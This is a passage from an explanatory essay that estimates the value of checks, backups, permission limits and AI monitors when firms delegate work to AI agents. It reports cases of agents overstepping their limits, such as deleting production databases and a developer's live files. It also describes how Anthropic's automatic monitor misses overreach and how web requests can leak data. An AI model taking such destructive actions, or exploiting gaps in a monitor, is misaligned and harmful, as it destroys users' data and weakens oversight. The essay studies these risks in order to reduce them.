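The formula assumes that the firm would delegate anyway. If the risk were 1 in 2,500, the expected loss would be $400 a run and the firm should refuse to delegate unchecked. An 80% check would cut the expected loss to $80 and make each run worth $120 before the cost of checking. The check is therefore worth up to $120, although it prevents $320 of expected losses, because the firm could have avoided all $400 by keeping the job. With a check, the break-even probability becomes

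(*b* − *c*) ÷ ((1 − *d*) × *L*)

For a $20 check that catches 80%, that is about 1 in 1,100, compared with 1 in 5,000 without it.

Checking every run is rarely best. Suppose a check costs $30 and catches 80% of failures, for the firm whose safer runs (four-fifths of the total) carry a risk of 1 in 40,000 and whose riskier runs carry 1 in 2,500. Checking a safer run is worth only $20, so the firm should skip it. Checking a riskier run turns a job the firm should refuse into one worth $90. Checking only the riskier runs brings in $316,000 a year, against $300,000 for checking them all and $280,000 for delegating only the safer ones unchecked.

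Selective review works only if the firm can tell which runs are risky. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. On 2,000 runs a year, the second system would need 192 fewer reviews, a difference that a buyer who compared only accuracy would miss.

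### Before or after the action

A review that comes after the action can't prevent an irreversible loss. If the agent has paid $1 million to a fraudster and the money has left the country, *d* is zero however carefully someone reads the log. A later review can help while losses are still growing, as Leeson's losses did for two and a half years, or while a bank can recall the payment.

Reviewing an agent's logs after the fact is mainly useful for learning how it fails. In the staged example from the previous section, the agent deletes live data in 1 run out of 2,000, but the backups work four times out of five. A firm that learns only from severe failures sees about one every five years. If it reads the logs, it finds about one deletion a year, most of them harmless, and can change the agent's instructions or access before a deletion that the backups can't reverse. Reviews after the fact also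 don't delay the work, and the firm can read only a sample of the logs, though a 10% sample would include any given deletion only one time in ten.

Reviews can also discourage carelessness among the people responsible for the agent, such as the employee who writes its instructions or the supplier who wants to renew the contract.

### Work that is cheap to automate and expensive to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the same comparison to a whole economy. They argue that the limit on what people gain from agents will be the capacity to verify the agents' work. In the simple version of their model, each task *i* has two costs:

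cost to automate = *i* ÷ *K*

cost to verify = *w* × *t* ÷ *E*

The tasks run from easiest to hardest to automate, and *K* stands for computing power and accumulated knowledge. In the second line, *w* is the wage of an expert reviewer, *E* is the reviewer's experience, and *t* is the time before the truth about the result comes out. That time is milliseconds for a programming error that stops the code from compiling and years for a venture-capital investment. A task is worth automating if the first cost is below the human wage, and worth verifying if the second is below a budget *B*, the most that anyone would pay to verify it. This gives four zones:

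| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Costly to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

As *K* grows, tasks move from the bottom row to the top, but nothing moves them to the left. Experience may even shrink, because junior workers gain it by doing the routine work that agents take over. In the model, long-run experience is proportional to hours of practice, so if automation halves those hours and nothing replaces them, the cost of each verification eventually doubles.

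Firms deploy agents in the Runaway Risk Zone because failure costs them less than verification would, and other people bear the rest of the cost of failure. Catalini and colleagues call the result a "Trojan Horse" externality: output that passes the available tests but isn't what people wanted. Its size is the amount of agent work, multiplied by the share nobody verifies and by how far agents have drifted from human intent. In the running example, suppose customers bear $700,000 of the $1 million loss. A check that catches 80% of failures is then worth $80 to everyone together but only $24 to the firm, so the firm will skip the check if it costs $50, even though its total benefit exceeds its cost.

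The weakest part of the theory is its forecast that the gap must widen. The model includes computing power in the cost to automate but not in the cost to verify, so growth in computing can lower only the first. The model also allows AI to do the verifying, at a cost that falls towards zero, but Catalini and colleagues then add a large penalty, assumed rather than measured, for mistakes that the agent and its checker share.

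The time it takes to find out whether the work was correct is also a doubtful measure of what a check costs. The stated rationale is that somebody is liable for an undetected error during that time. But a clerk can compare a bank account number with the supplier's records in a minute, even if a fraud would otherwise take months to surface.

Finally, only verified agent work adds to output in the model, which is too strict. If the firm's 80% check cost $90, the task would be too costly to verify, yet each unchecked run would still gain $100 on average. Harmless tasks can also be too costly to verify, since nobody would pay much to check work whose failure costs a dollar. Firms will delegate tasks that are too costly to verify without checking them, but they have to compare the saving with the expected loss to know whether that is a mistake.

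### Why people miss rare errors

So far we have treated *d* as a fixed number, but for human reviewers it seems to fall as failures become rarer. This would make a 1 in 10,000 failure especially hard for them to catch.

In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for a target and varied how often it was there. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* gives the results:

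| How often the target appeared | Share of targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Mitroff and Biggs studied even rarer targets in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysing millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A severe failure in the running example is 15 times rarer than the 0.15% threshold. If a reviewer finds 27% of these failures, a check is worth $27.

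Experts also miss a higher share of problems when problems are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. The hospital's specialists missed a much higher share of these cancers than six radiologists who later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer.

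People may miss rare targets because they become worse at telling a target from the background, or because they demand more evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the evidence people demand, but no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from the background. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, which may mean that weak results went unpublished, so the true average shift is probably smaller. Most of the studies used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time.

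Demanding more evidence before raising an alarm makes sense if a miss costs about as much as a false alarm, but here a miss costs far more. If stopping a run to look again costs $10 and would prevent a $1 million loss, a reviewer should stop it whenever the chance of failure is above 1 in 100,000. The chance is already 1 in 10,000 before anyone looks, so a reviewer should approve a run only after finding evidence that makes failure at least ten times less likely. Someone who has just approved a thousand harmless runs has learned to do nearly the opposite, approving each run unless something looks wrong. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift toward demanding more evidence was larger when people were told after every search whether they were right, probably because they nearly always heard that nothing had been there. Reviewers get the same kind of feedback in ordinary work.

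Inattention can also make people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many missed rare targets are hasty answers that people correct when given the chance. That suggests adding a short delay, with a cancel button, before a dangerous command takes effect. Other remedies have done less well. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including pairing searchers and forcing slower answers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one improved detection of the rare targets. It mixed in bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and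 it also raised false alarms. Planting test cases is a similar idea, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that in breast screening it improved sensitivity no more than a second reader did.

### How people review agents

Searching an image is different from reading a command, so direct evidence on agents matters more. Most of it comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone shows little, because most requests are safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

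Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If those rates applied to the firm's severe failures, a human check would be worth $17 a run at the start of the day and $5 by the end.

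Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to replace these requests with an automatic check. The testers worked on practice code and had nothing of their own to lose, so a developer guarding a live customer database might read more carefully than they did. But the commands were obviously dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, both of which should have made detection easier.

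Users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in a mode that skips every approval request, whether from fatigue or because somebody else would bear the loss. When the agent does ask for approval, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single commands. A plan is easier to judge than a command that follows a long series of others, though the agent may not follow the plan once it is approved.

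People also don't notice that they are reviewing badly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a visible failure, or code with a hidden defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling very confident, because their general checks couldn't have exposed the problem. In the team's earlier interviews, one user said they looked closely at the agent's work only when the code failed to run.

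A better display may not make checking more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer, and tests a new interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With the new interface, people found errors faster and felt surer of their answers, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The time saved is a benefit because it lowers *c*, but the extra confidence could be harmful if it leads a firm to give the agent more access.

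A reviewer's skill may fade over longer periods. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews automation research going back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures. The paper recommends deliberate pauses, rotating reviewers and keeping up the skills of the job itself. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from kinds of automation other than AI agents.

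### When errors come in clusters

A supervisor can also vary how closely they check as the work proceeds. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan and colleagues ask when a person should take over from an agent, how closely to check, and when to hand the work back. They start from the finding, described earlier, that an agent's recent errors help predict its next ones.

Memory improves the forecasts modestly. The AgentLogs test covered 78 coding sessions containing 52 errors. Spread over those errors, the gain is equivalent to giving each one about 20% more probability than a forecast without memory did, with a 90% interval of roughly 6% to 40%. On ODCV-Bench, the benchmark with competing goals, the agents failed at 270 of 9,017 decisions, and the equivalent gain is about 15%. Neither estimate accounts for mistakes in labelling the errors.

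To describe the clustering they use a *Hawkes process*, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Seismologists use it for aftershocks. With one kind of error and a simple fading memory, the rate at time *t* is

*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *a* × e^(−*k*(*t* − *s*))

Here *μ* is the baseline rate, and the sum runs over the times *s* of all past errors. Each error adds *a* to the rate, and the addition fades at speed *k*. On average, each error directly causes *n* = *a*/*k* more. Those cause others in turn, so one original error leads to 1/(1 − *n*) errors in all, including itself. If *n* is 0.5, the total is two.

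The full model has two kinds of error, wrong beliefs about the project and invalid actions, and each can trigger the other. The supervisor runs the project in one of two modes. In the first, a person directs the work with AI help and chooses how much effort to put into checking. In the second, the agent works alone. The supervisor tries to maximise project quality minus the costs of operation, checking, handovers and instability. The supervisor sets the rate of handovers, which aren't instant. At two per hour, the average wait is 30 minutes, so a handover can't serve as an emergency stop.

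Yan and colleagues built a simulated project and trained a policy on it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. The policy receives a running record of past errors that fades at several speeds. Higher scores are better, and the units have no meaning outside the simulation:

| Policy | Agent in control at the start | Person in control at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate ideal with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
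| Learned, with a fading record of errors | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned, without that record | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Agent throughout | −98.1 | |
| Person throughout | | −96.0 |

Switching control helped, but it was better than leaving a person in charge from the start only with the record of errors. The best amount of human control also varied greatly with the assumptions. When the agent started in control, people ran the project 46% of the time in the standard case. That share fell to 1% when errors triggered half as many others, and rose to 74% when they triggered one and a half times as many. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 25% below the standard level to 25% above it cut the human share from 76% to 14%.

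These experiments can show that adaptive checking is worthwhile if errors cluster and checking breaks up the clusters, but the simulation assumes that checking does this rather than testing it. It also assumes that the supervisor learns of every error immediately. Checking in the simulation reduces the number of follow-on errors but not the severity of any error. In the simple version above, half of full effort would lower *n* from 0.5 to 0.25 and the total from two errors to about 1.3, but it would not prevent the first. Adaptive checking therefore doesn't help if the first error destroys the database. It suits disasters that follow visible trouble. In the Replit case, smaller faults came days before the deletion, and a supervisor following such a policy would probably have tightened control by then.

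### A second model as the checker

A model can check an agent's work without fatigue, and it costs far less than a person. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people blocked 13.6%. The automatic check did equally well late in a session. If it also blocked 89% of the firm's severe failures, it would be worth up to $89 a run.

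Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode checks an agent's actions. Simple rules let through actions that can't do much harm, such as reading a file. A second model examines the rest before they run. It first makes a quick judgment that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about any action it would block. If it still blocks the action, the agent has to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, a person takes over the decisions.

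In an earlier test, the complete check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

The quick judgment alone missed only 6.6% of those cases, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. If a run contains 100 actions that need checking, dropping the careful stage would catch another 10.4% of severe failures, worth $10.40 a run, and cause about eight more false alarms. That pays only if each false alarm costs less than about $1.30, which might be true if the agent tries another route, but not if a person has to sort it out.

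A check is worth less if the checker shares the agent's mistakes, and a second check is worth less if it misses the same failures as the first. Suppose two checkers each catch 80% of severe failures. If their misses are independent, together they catch 96%, and the second is worth $16 a run. If the second is certain to miss half of the failures that the first misses, and catches 80% of the rest, together they catch 88% and the second is worth $8. If they miss exactly the same failures, the second is worth nothing.

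The same problem can affect a single checker. It may do well on dangerous commands invented for a test but badly on those an agent actually produces, because whatever misled the agent also misleads the checker. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. Its automatic check missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to leak data, 11% of the planted commands and 17% of the real cases. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the tests covered different kinds of danger and Anthropic changed the check between them.

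Anthropic tries to keep the checker's judgment independent of the agent's by showing it only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision. The checker got worse at spotting overreach when it was also given the explanations and the results of earlier actions. Hiding the explanations removes one source of shared mistakes, but two models with similar training may still misunderstand a situation in the same way.

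Human reviewers' mistakes aren't fully independent of the model's either. In the main experiment, people refused 137 of the 937 commands that the automatic check blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 it let through (5%). The commands the check missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Having these reviewers check the commands it let through would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. That gain is worth 57 cents a run, enough to pay for about half a minute of a reviewer's time.

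Even so, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is reasonable if they see few requests and many of those are truly dangerous. In the staged example, 1 run in 50 reaches a point where the agent could delete live data, and in 1 of 40 such cases it would. A reviewer who looks only at those moments sees 40 a year, and 2.5% of them are dangerous, compared with 0.05% of all runs. Suppose each review takes half an hour, and borrow the detection rates from the search experiments, 27% for the rarest targets and 70% for targets at 1%:

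| What the person reviews | Reviews a year | Detection | Expected loss prevented | Cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every run | 2,000 | 27% | $54,000 | $60,000 |
| Only chances to delete live data | 40 | 70% | $140,000 | $1,200 |

Reviewing every run costs more than it saves, while 40 well-chosen reviews prevent more than twice as much loss at a fiftieth of the cost. The second row assumes that every severe failure passes through the one point where those reviews take place. If a quarter of the failures bypassed it, the 40 reviews would still prevent $105,000 in losses a year.

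## How far can technical limits reduce the loss?

### Two ways to lower an expected loss

Checks make severe failures less likely, and a firm can also reduce the loss when one happens. Economists usually call the first approach *self-protection* and the second *self-insurance*, terms from Ehrlich and Becker's *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972). Self-insurance involves no insurance company. *Prevention and precaution*, by Courbage, Rey and Treich, gives everyday examples. A stronger lock makes a burglary less likely, a sprinkler system reduces the damage from a fire, and good brakes make a car accident both less likely and less severe. For computers, *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) treats a firewall as self-protection and a backup as self-insurance. Checking an agent's work is self-protection, while containment is mainly self-insurance.

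Suppose the firm in the running example sets up a backup that cuts the cost of a severe failure from $1 million to $50,000. The expected loss falls from $100 a run to $5, so over 2,000 runs the backup is worth up to $190,000 a year. The break-even probability rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 250.

The firm can also find out sooner whether its agent is safe enough. By the rule of three, it now needs 750 runs without a severe failure to show that the risk is below break-even, which takes four and a half months instead of seven and a half years.

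Small firms gain even more. For the firm worth $1.2 million, which should have refused the agent, the backup cuts the cost of the risk from $215 a run to about $5. A check helps such a firm less reliably, because if it misses a failure, the firm loses the $1 million on top of what it paid for the check. Courbage and colleagues report that, for the same reason, more risk-averse people always spend more on self-insurance but not always more on self-protection.

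### Why a second layer is worth less

Once the backup is in place, the expected loss is $5 a run, so a check that catches 80% of severe failures is worth $4 a run, compared with $80 without the backup. Likewise, if the firm already has the check, the expected loss is $20 a run, and the backup is worth $19 instead of $95.

For a single firm, the model of Grossklags and colleagues gives an expected loss of

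*p* × *L* × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *e*)

where *s* is the share of the loss that self-insurance removes and *e* is the share of failures that self-protection stops. Because the terms multiply, each measure reduces only the loss that the other leaves. Checking and containment are therefore partial substitutes: having one makes the other less valuable, but not worthless.

Suppose the check costs $20 a run and the backup costs $60,000 a year, or $30 a run:

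| Protection | Expected loss per run | Cost per run | Gain from delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Check only | $20 | $20 | $160 |
| Backup only | $5 | $30 | $165 |
| Both | $1 | $50 | $149 |

Buying both is worse than buying either one. A firm that already pays for the check could easily reject the backup because adding it would cost $30 and save only $19. It would then overlook that replacing the check with the backup would gain it $5 a run.

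Heinzel and Peter (2021), in *Precautionary motives with multiple instruments*, find similar effects in a model where people can save money as well as reduce the probability or size of a loss. People who use one option more use the others less, and this effect can be strong enough that a riskier income leads them to spend less on one of them.

Real behaviour doesn't always follow this pattern. *Protecting against disaster risks* surveyed more than 1,000 New York homeowners after Hurricane Sandy and found that those with flood insurance were more likely to have taken measures well in advance to reduce damage. They were less likely to take emergency measures when a flood was imminent. One plausible reason for the overlap is that cautious people buy several kinds of protection. A firm with both checks and backups may likewise be cautious, without having worked out that both are worth the money.

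The price of a backup doesn't depend on how often the firm needs it. Ehrlich and Becker concluded from this that people have less reason to self-insure against rare losses than to buy insurance. The $60,000 backup pays for itself only if the agent's risk is above about 1 in 32,000. But the same backup also protects against failed disks and staff mistakes, so the agent's risk doesn't have to justify the whole cost.

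A larger problem is that backups fail, and often nobody notices until they need one. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*. The programme director blamed a failed backup system. The raw footage survived, so the season needed re-editing but not refilming. The broadcaster, TV4, attributed the loss to "the human factor", not AI.

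If the firm's backup works only 80% of the time, the average severe loss is $240,000 and the expected loss is $24 a run. The backup is worth $76 a run instead of $95, and the check is worth about $19 instead of $4. Practising restores may be a better use of money than checking. If drills raised the backup's reliability to 95%, they would be worth up to $28,500 a year.

### What each limit costs

The cheapest limit is often to withhold access the job doesn't need. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had found an access token, a code that works like a password, on the user's machine. According to Abdelwahab, the token covered everything in the customer's account with Railway, the cloud provider. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but its design didn't make the right choice obvious. A narrower token would have cost the customer almost nothing. Narrow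 permissions can make a loss less likely as well as smaller.

Withholding access costs more when the agent sometimes needs it. In the staged example, the agent has a chance to delete live data in 40 runs a year. If the firm removes the agent's permission to delete, a person has to do those 40 jobs from scratch, and the firm gives up $8,000 in savings. It avoids $200,000 in expected losses, assuming every severe failure involves a deletion. The 40 half-hour reviews in the previous section cost $1,200 and prevented $140,000 in expected losses, so under that assumption withholding the permission is better by about $53,000 a year.

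A *spending cap* limits the loss directly, but larger jobs go back to people. Suppose the firm's agent makes payments, and a severe failure always loses as much as the cap allows. The shares of runs that fit under each cap are illustrative:

| Cap on a run's total spending | Runs the agent can still do | Expected loss on each | Average gain across all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100% | $100 | $100 |
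| $100,000 | 95% | $10 | $180.50 |
| $10,000 | 60% | $1 | $119.40 |

The tightest cap removes nearly all the risk, but the firm loses two-fifths of its savings. A cap also makes heavy-tailed losses much less worrying, because the average loss from spending can't exceed the cap. But the cap has to apply to total spending and stop the agent when it is reached. With a limit of $10,000 per payment, an agent can still lose $1 million in 100 payments, and Knight Capital's $2 million limit didn't stop the trading.

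Backups need to be beyond the agent's reach. Railway could recover PocketOS's data even though the attached backups had been deleted, because it keeps separate off-site copies for disasters such as a data-centre failure. It keeps these copies whether or not the customer has set up backups. Railway has since added a delay before backups are deleted as well.

Even a good backup may miss records made since it was taken. According to Railway's documentation, ordinary backups restore a database to fixed times, while continuous archiving can restore it to any moment. If re-entering the missing records accounts for half of the firm's remaining $50,000 loss, continuous archiving is worth up to $2.50 a run, or $5,000 a year.

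Restoring an old version can also destroy good work done since. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had an agent edit a file and someone else edit it afterwards, then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved file erased the later edit every time. A method that merges the versions kept the later edit when it was in a different paragraph, but left the decision to a person when both edits changed the same line. Undoing a mistake therefore costs more the longer it goes unnoticed.

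In a *separate test environment*, the agent works on a copy, so the firm pays to build the copy and keep it up to date. This protects the original files only if the copy is fully separate from them. In September 2026 a developer reported that Anthropic's Claude Code had deleted about 48,000 of his working files in just over 100 seconds, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*. He had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone, and the first ten of its 11 tasks had gone well. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) explains that the test environment contained 614 folders that were pointers to his live files. When the agent cleaned up the test environment, it followed the pointers and deleted the live files. It also destroyed the saved file history he could have used to recover them.

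With *staged release*, a firm applies a change to a small part of its business first. Suppose it sends a new price list to 5% of customers a day before sending it to the rest. If the list has a fault that would lose $1 million across all customers, and the firm catches it within that day, the loss falls to roughly $50,000. This delays every change by a day, including the good ones, and doesn't catch faults that take a month to appear.

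*Delayed execution* gives people time to cancel an action before it becomes final. Railway's website already held deleted databases for 48 hours, but deletions through its programming interface, which agents and scripts use, took effect at once. The agent used this interface. Earlier in April 2026, another customer had asked for help after losing a database, and a Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48-hour window didn't apply to deletions through the programming interface. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that the interface now had the same delay.

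Holding deleted data for two days costs little more than storage, but holding a payment that long may lose a discount or annoy a supplier. Either delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake within those two days.

Few agent systems can undo their own actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep a memory between tasks, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back a bad decision. Methods for reversing effects outside the agent, such as a payment, were rarer still. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains the difficulty by separating an agent's beliefs from its effects on the world. Software can always delete a false belief from the agent's context, but it can reverse only some of the agent's actions.

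*POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that plans a compensating action for each step of a job, such as cancelling a booking, and carries out these actions in reverse order if the job fails.

### Sorting tasks by reversibility and verifiability

A firm can't afford to apply every limit to every task, so it needs a way to decide which tasks get which limits. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, the Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev and colleagues, proposes a general framework that treats delegation as a series of decisions about who does a task and with what authority, responsibility and accountability. It lists 11 task characteristics that should guide these decisions, including cost, duration and *criticality*, which covers how severe the consequences of failure would be.

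The two task properties that matter most for containment are reversibility and *verifiability*, which depends on how hard and expensive it is to confirm that the result is right. A mathematical proof that a computer can check is highly verifiable, while open-ended research is not.

The framework sets an agent's freedom, and the response when it fails, according to how reversible the task is. An agent can have standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and if it fails, the system can give the task to another agent. For high-stakes tasks, the agent gets access only for the duration of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. If an irreversible, critical task starts to go wrong, the system must stop it immediately or call in a person.

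The framework divides work according to how easily the results can be checked. If nobody can check a result at reasonable cost, the framework splits the task into smaller parts until each has a suitable test.

Tomašev and colleagues give no figures for the cost of these measures. They accept that the overhead could exceed the value of a small task, and suggest skipping most of it for short, predictable, low-stakes tasks.

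Consider how the two characteristics apply to a code change, a payment and an email containing personal data.

A code change looks like the easiest case because automatic tests can check much of it and developers keep old versions. It is easy to reverse before release, but may not be afterwards. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, the standard undo command fully reversed an ordinary saved change. But after a colleague had saved a later change, the same command removed the colleague's work and left the agent's in place. Restoring an old version also doesn't undo what the new code did while it was running, such as charging 500 customers twice.

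A payment is harder to classify. Tomašev and colleagues count a financial trade as irreversible, but a regular supplier who receives too much will probably return it or deduct it from the next invoice, while a fraudster won't. The payment is also easy to check beforehand against the supplier's records. If a third party holds the money in *escrow* until a period for disputes ends, the payment can be reversed during that period. The framework proposes escrow for payments to agents, and a firm could use it for some of its own payments.

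The classification works best for the email. Once an outsider has read someone's medical details, deleting the message from the server doesn't undo the disclosure. The email is also hard to verify, because a program can confirm the address but may not be able to tell whether the recipient is entitled to every detail. Both are reasons to have a person approve it. However, an email confirming a lunch appointment is just as irreversible and doesn't need approval. Reversibility therefore has to be considered together with the size of the possible loss, which the framework covers under criticality.

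Waghmare and Sufi use a finer scale, which handles the payment better:

| Class | Can the effect be undone? | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing to undo | Act alone |
| Restorable | Yes, exactly | Act, then tell someone |
| Compensable | A further action puts things right at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Only with a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
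| Irreversible | No | Never act alone |

They applied the scale to 536 tools that agents can use. In their draft ratings, 203 of the tools change something, and 115 of those make irreversible changes. These ratings are uncertain. Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI help, agreed with 75, and put 67 tools in a higher class. The right rating depends heavily on circumstances that can't be inferred from a tool's name, such as whether an outsider has already seen the change.

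Asking a person is also expensive. Waghmare and Sufi applied a version of these rules to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doing ordinary tasks. The rules would have paused the agent about 1.57 times per run, and only 119 of 770 successful runs would have finished without a pause. If each pause takes five minutes of a person's time at $60 an hour, the pauses cost nearly $8 a run. That would be reasonable against an expected loss of $100, but it is more than the $5 expected loss that remains after the backup.

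### Losses that limits can't contain

A backup is worth much less if some severe failures disclose information instead of destroying it. A firm can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but it can't do the same for a customer's medical history. Suppose half of the firm's severe failures are deletions and half are disclosures, each costing $1 million. The backup doesn't reduce losses from disclosures, so the expected loss falls only to $52.50 a run. A check that catches 80% of failures is now worth $42 a run, of which $40 comes from disclosures. The firm should spend its checking budget on information leaving the company and rely on the backup for most deletions.

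Limits can still make a disclosure smaller if they apply before it happens. An agent that can open only one customer's record at a time can't send out 100,000 records in one message.

A cap on the dose an agent can order, or on how fast it can move a machine, may prevent an injury or make it less serious. But no backup can reverse an injury, and money can compensate the victim without restoring their health.

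A firm's reputation can stay damaged after a technically perfect recovery. PocketOS's customers still went through a 30-hour outage. If $300,000 of the firm's $1 million loss comes from customers who leave for good, no backup can reduce the loss below $300,000, so the check is worth at least $24 a run.

Limits on single actions can also miss harm that builds up over several. An agent may read a confidential file, which changes nothing, and later fetch a web page, which also seems harmless. But the page's address can carry the file's contents to whoever runs the website. Tomašev and colleagues warn that malicious people can split a harmful job into parts that each look innocent.

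Rules that take earlier steps into account can catch some harmful actions. Waghmare and Sufi examined 29 recorded attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. A rule that required approval only for changes would have paused 18 of them. A rule that also required approval for web requests made after the agent had read data, since these could leak it, would have paused all 29, with only nine more pauses across 1,209 ordinary runs. The whole improvement came from treating web requests as risky, so it may not carry over to other kinds of attack.

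Every estimate of a contained loss also assumes that the agent stays within its limits, which the July break-ins showed is not guaranteed.

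## Who pays when an agent causes a loss, and how does that change what is delegated?

The break-even rule assumes that whoever decides to delegate keeps the whole saving and pays for the whole loss. Often they don't. Someone who keeps the saving but doesn't pay for the loss will delegate too much.

Suppose a manager gets full credit for the $200 the firm saves on each run but bears only a tenth of a severe loss, perhaps because the worst the firm can do is dismiss her. A $1 million loss then costs her $100,000, so she breaks even at a failure probability of 1 in 500, ten times the firm's threshold of 1 in 5,000. If the agent's risk were 1 in 1,000, she would come out $100 ahead per run on average, while the firm would lose $800.

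More generally, if she gets a share *g* of the saving and bears a share *f* of the loss, her break-even probability is

(*g*/*f*) × (*b*/*L*)

Only the ratio of the shares matters. A manager with 5% of both would decide exactly as the firm would.

At the firm's actual risk of 1 in 10,000, the manager correctly decides to delegate, but she still undervalues protection. A check worth $80 a run to the firm is worth only $8 to her, so she would skip it at a price of $20. Turnover makes this worse, because if severe failures happen once every five years on average, a manager who changes jobs after two years has about a 67% chance of leaving before the first one.

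### Workers who choose how much to check

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model the same conflict for a worker who decides both whether to use AI and how carefully to check it. The worker delegates with probability *x* and puts effort *s* into checking. If a check exposes an error, the worker redoes the task by hand. The chance that the task succeeds is

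(1 − *x*) × *h* + *x* × *a* + *x* × (1 − *a*) × *φ*(*s*) × *h*

Here *h* and *a* are the chances that the human and the AI get the task right, and *φ*(*s*) is the chance that checking exposes an AI error.

The worker weighs success and failure against their own effort. The institution usually has more at stake in the result and takes only part of the worker's effort into account. If the two had the same stakes, giving the worker access to AI could never leave the institution worse off.

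The worker's payoff is linear in *x*, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. The worker therefore does the task by hand, delegates without checking, or delegates and checks. A small change in the worker's skill or the AI's accuracy can change which option is best, so unchecked work can appear suddenly.

In the paper's illustrative example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the institution, which gives the worker's effort 30% of the weight the worker does. If the task takes 2.5 units of effort, a worker who is bad at checking gains by delegating it unchecked, because they save that effort and lose only 1.4 units from extra failures, a net gain of 1.1. The institution gains 0.75 from the saved effort but loses 2.6 from the failures, a net loss of 1.85.

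Huang and colleagues prove that delegation hurts the institution whenever the worker's ability to catch errors is below a threshold, which depends on how efficiently the worker does the work themselves. Some workers who are moderately good at checking do more harm than workers who can't check at all, because they give up manual work before their checks are good enough to replace it.

A more accurate AI can also leave the institution worse off. Suppose the task takes a worker only 1 unit of effort. With the 65% AI, the worker would lose 1.4 units from extra failures by delegating without checking, so the worker does the task by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, that loss falls to 0.7 and the worker delegates. The institution then gains 0.3 from saved effort and loses 1.3 from failures. The problem disappears once the AI is as accurate as the worker.

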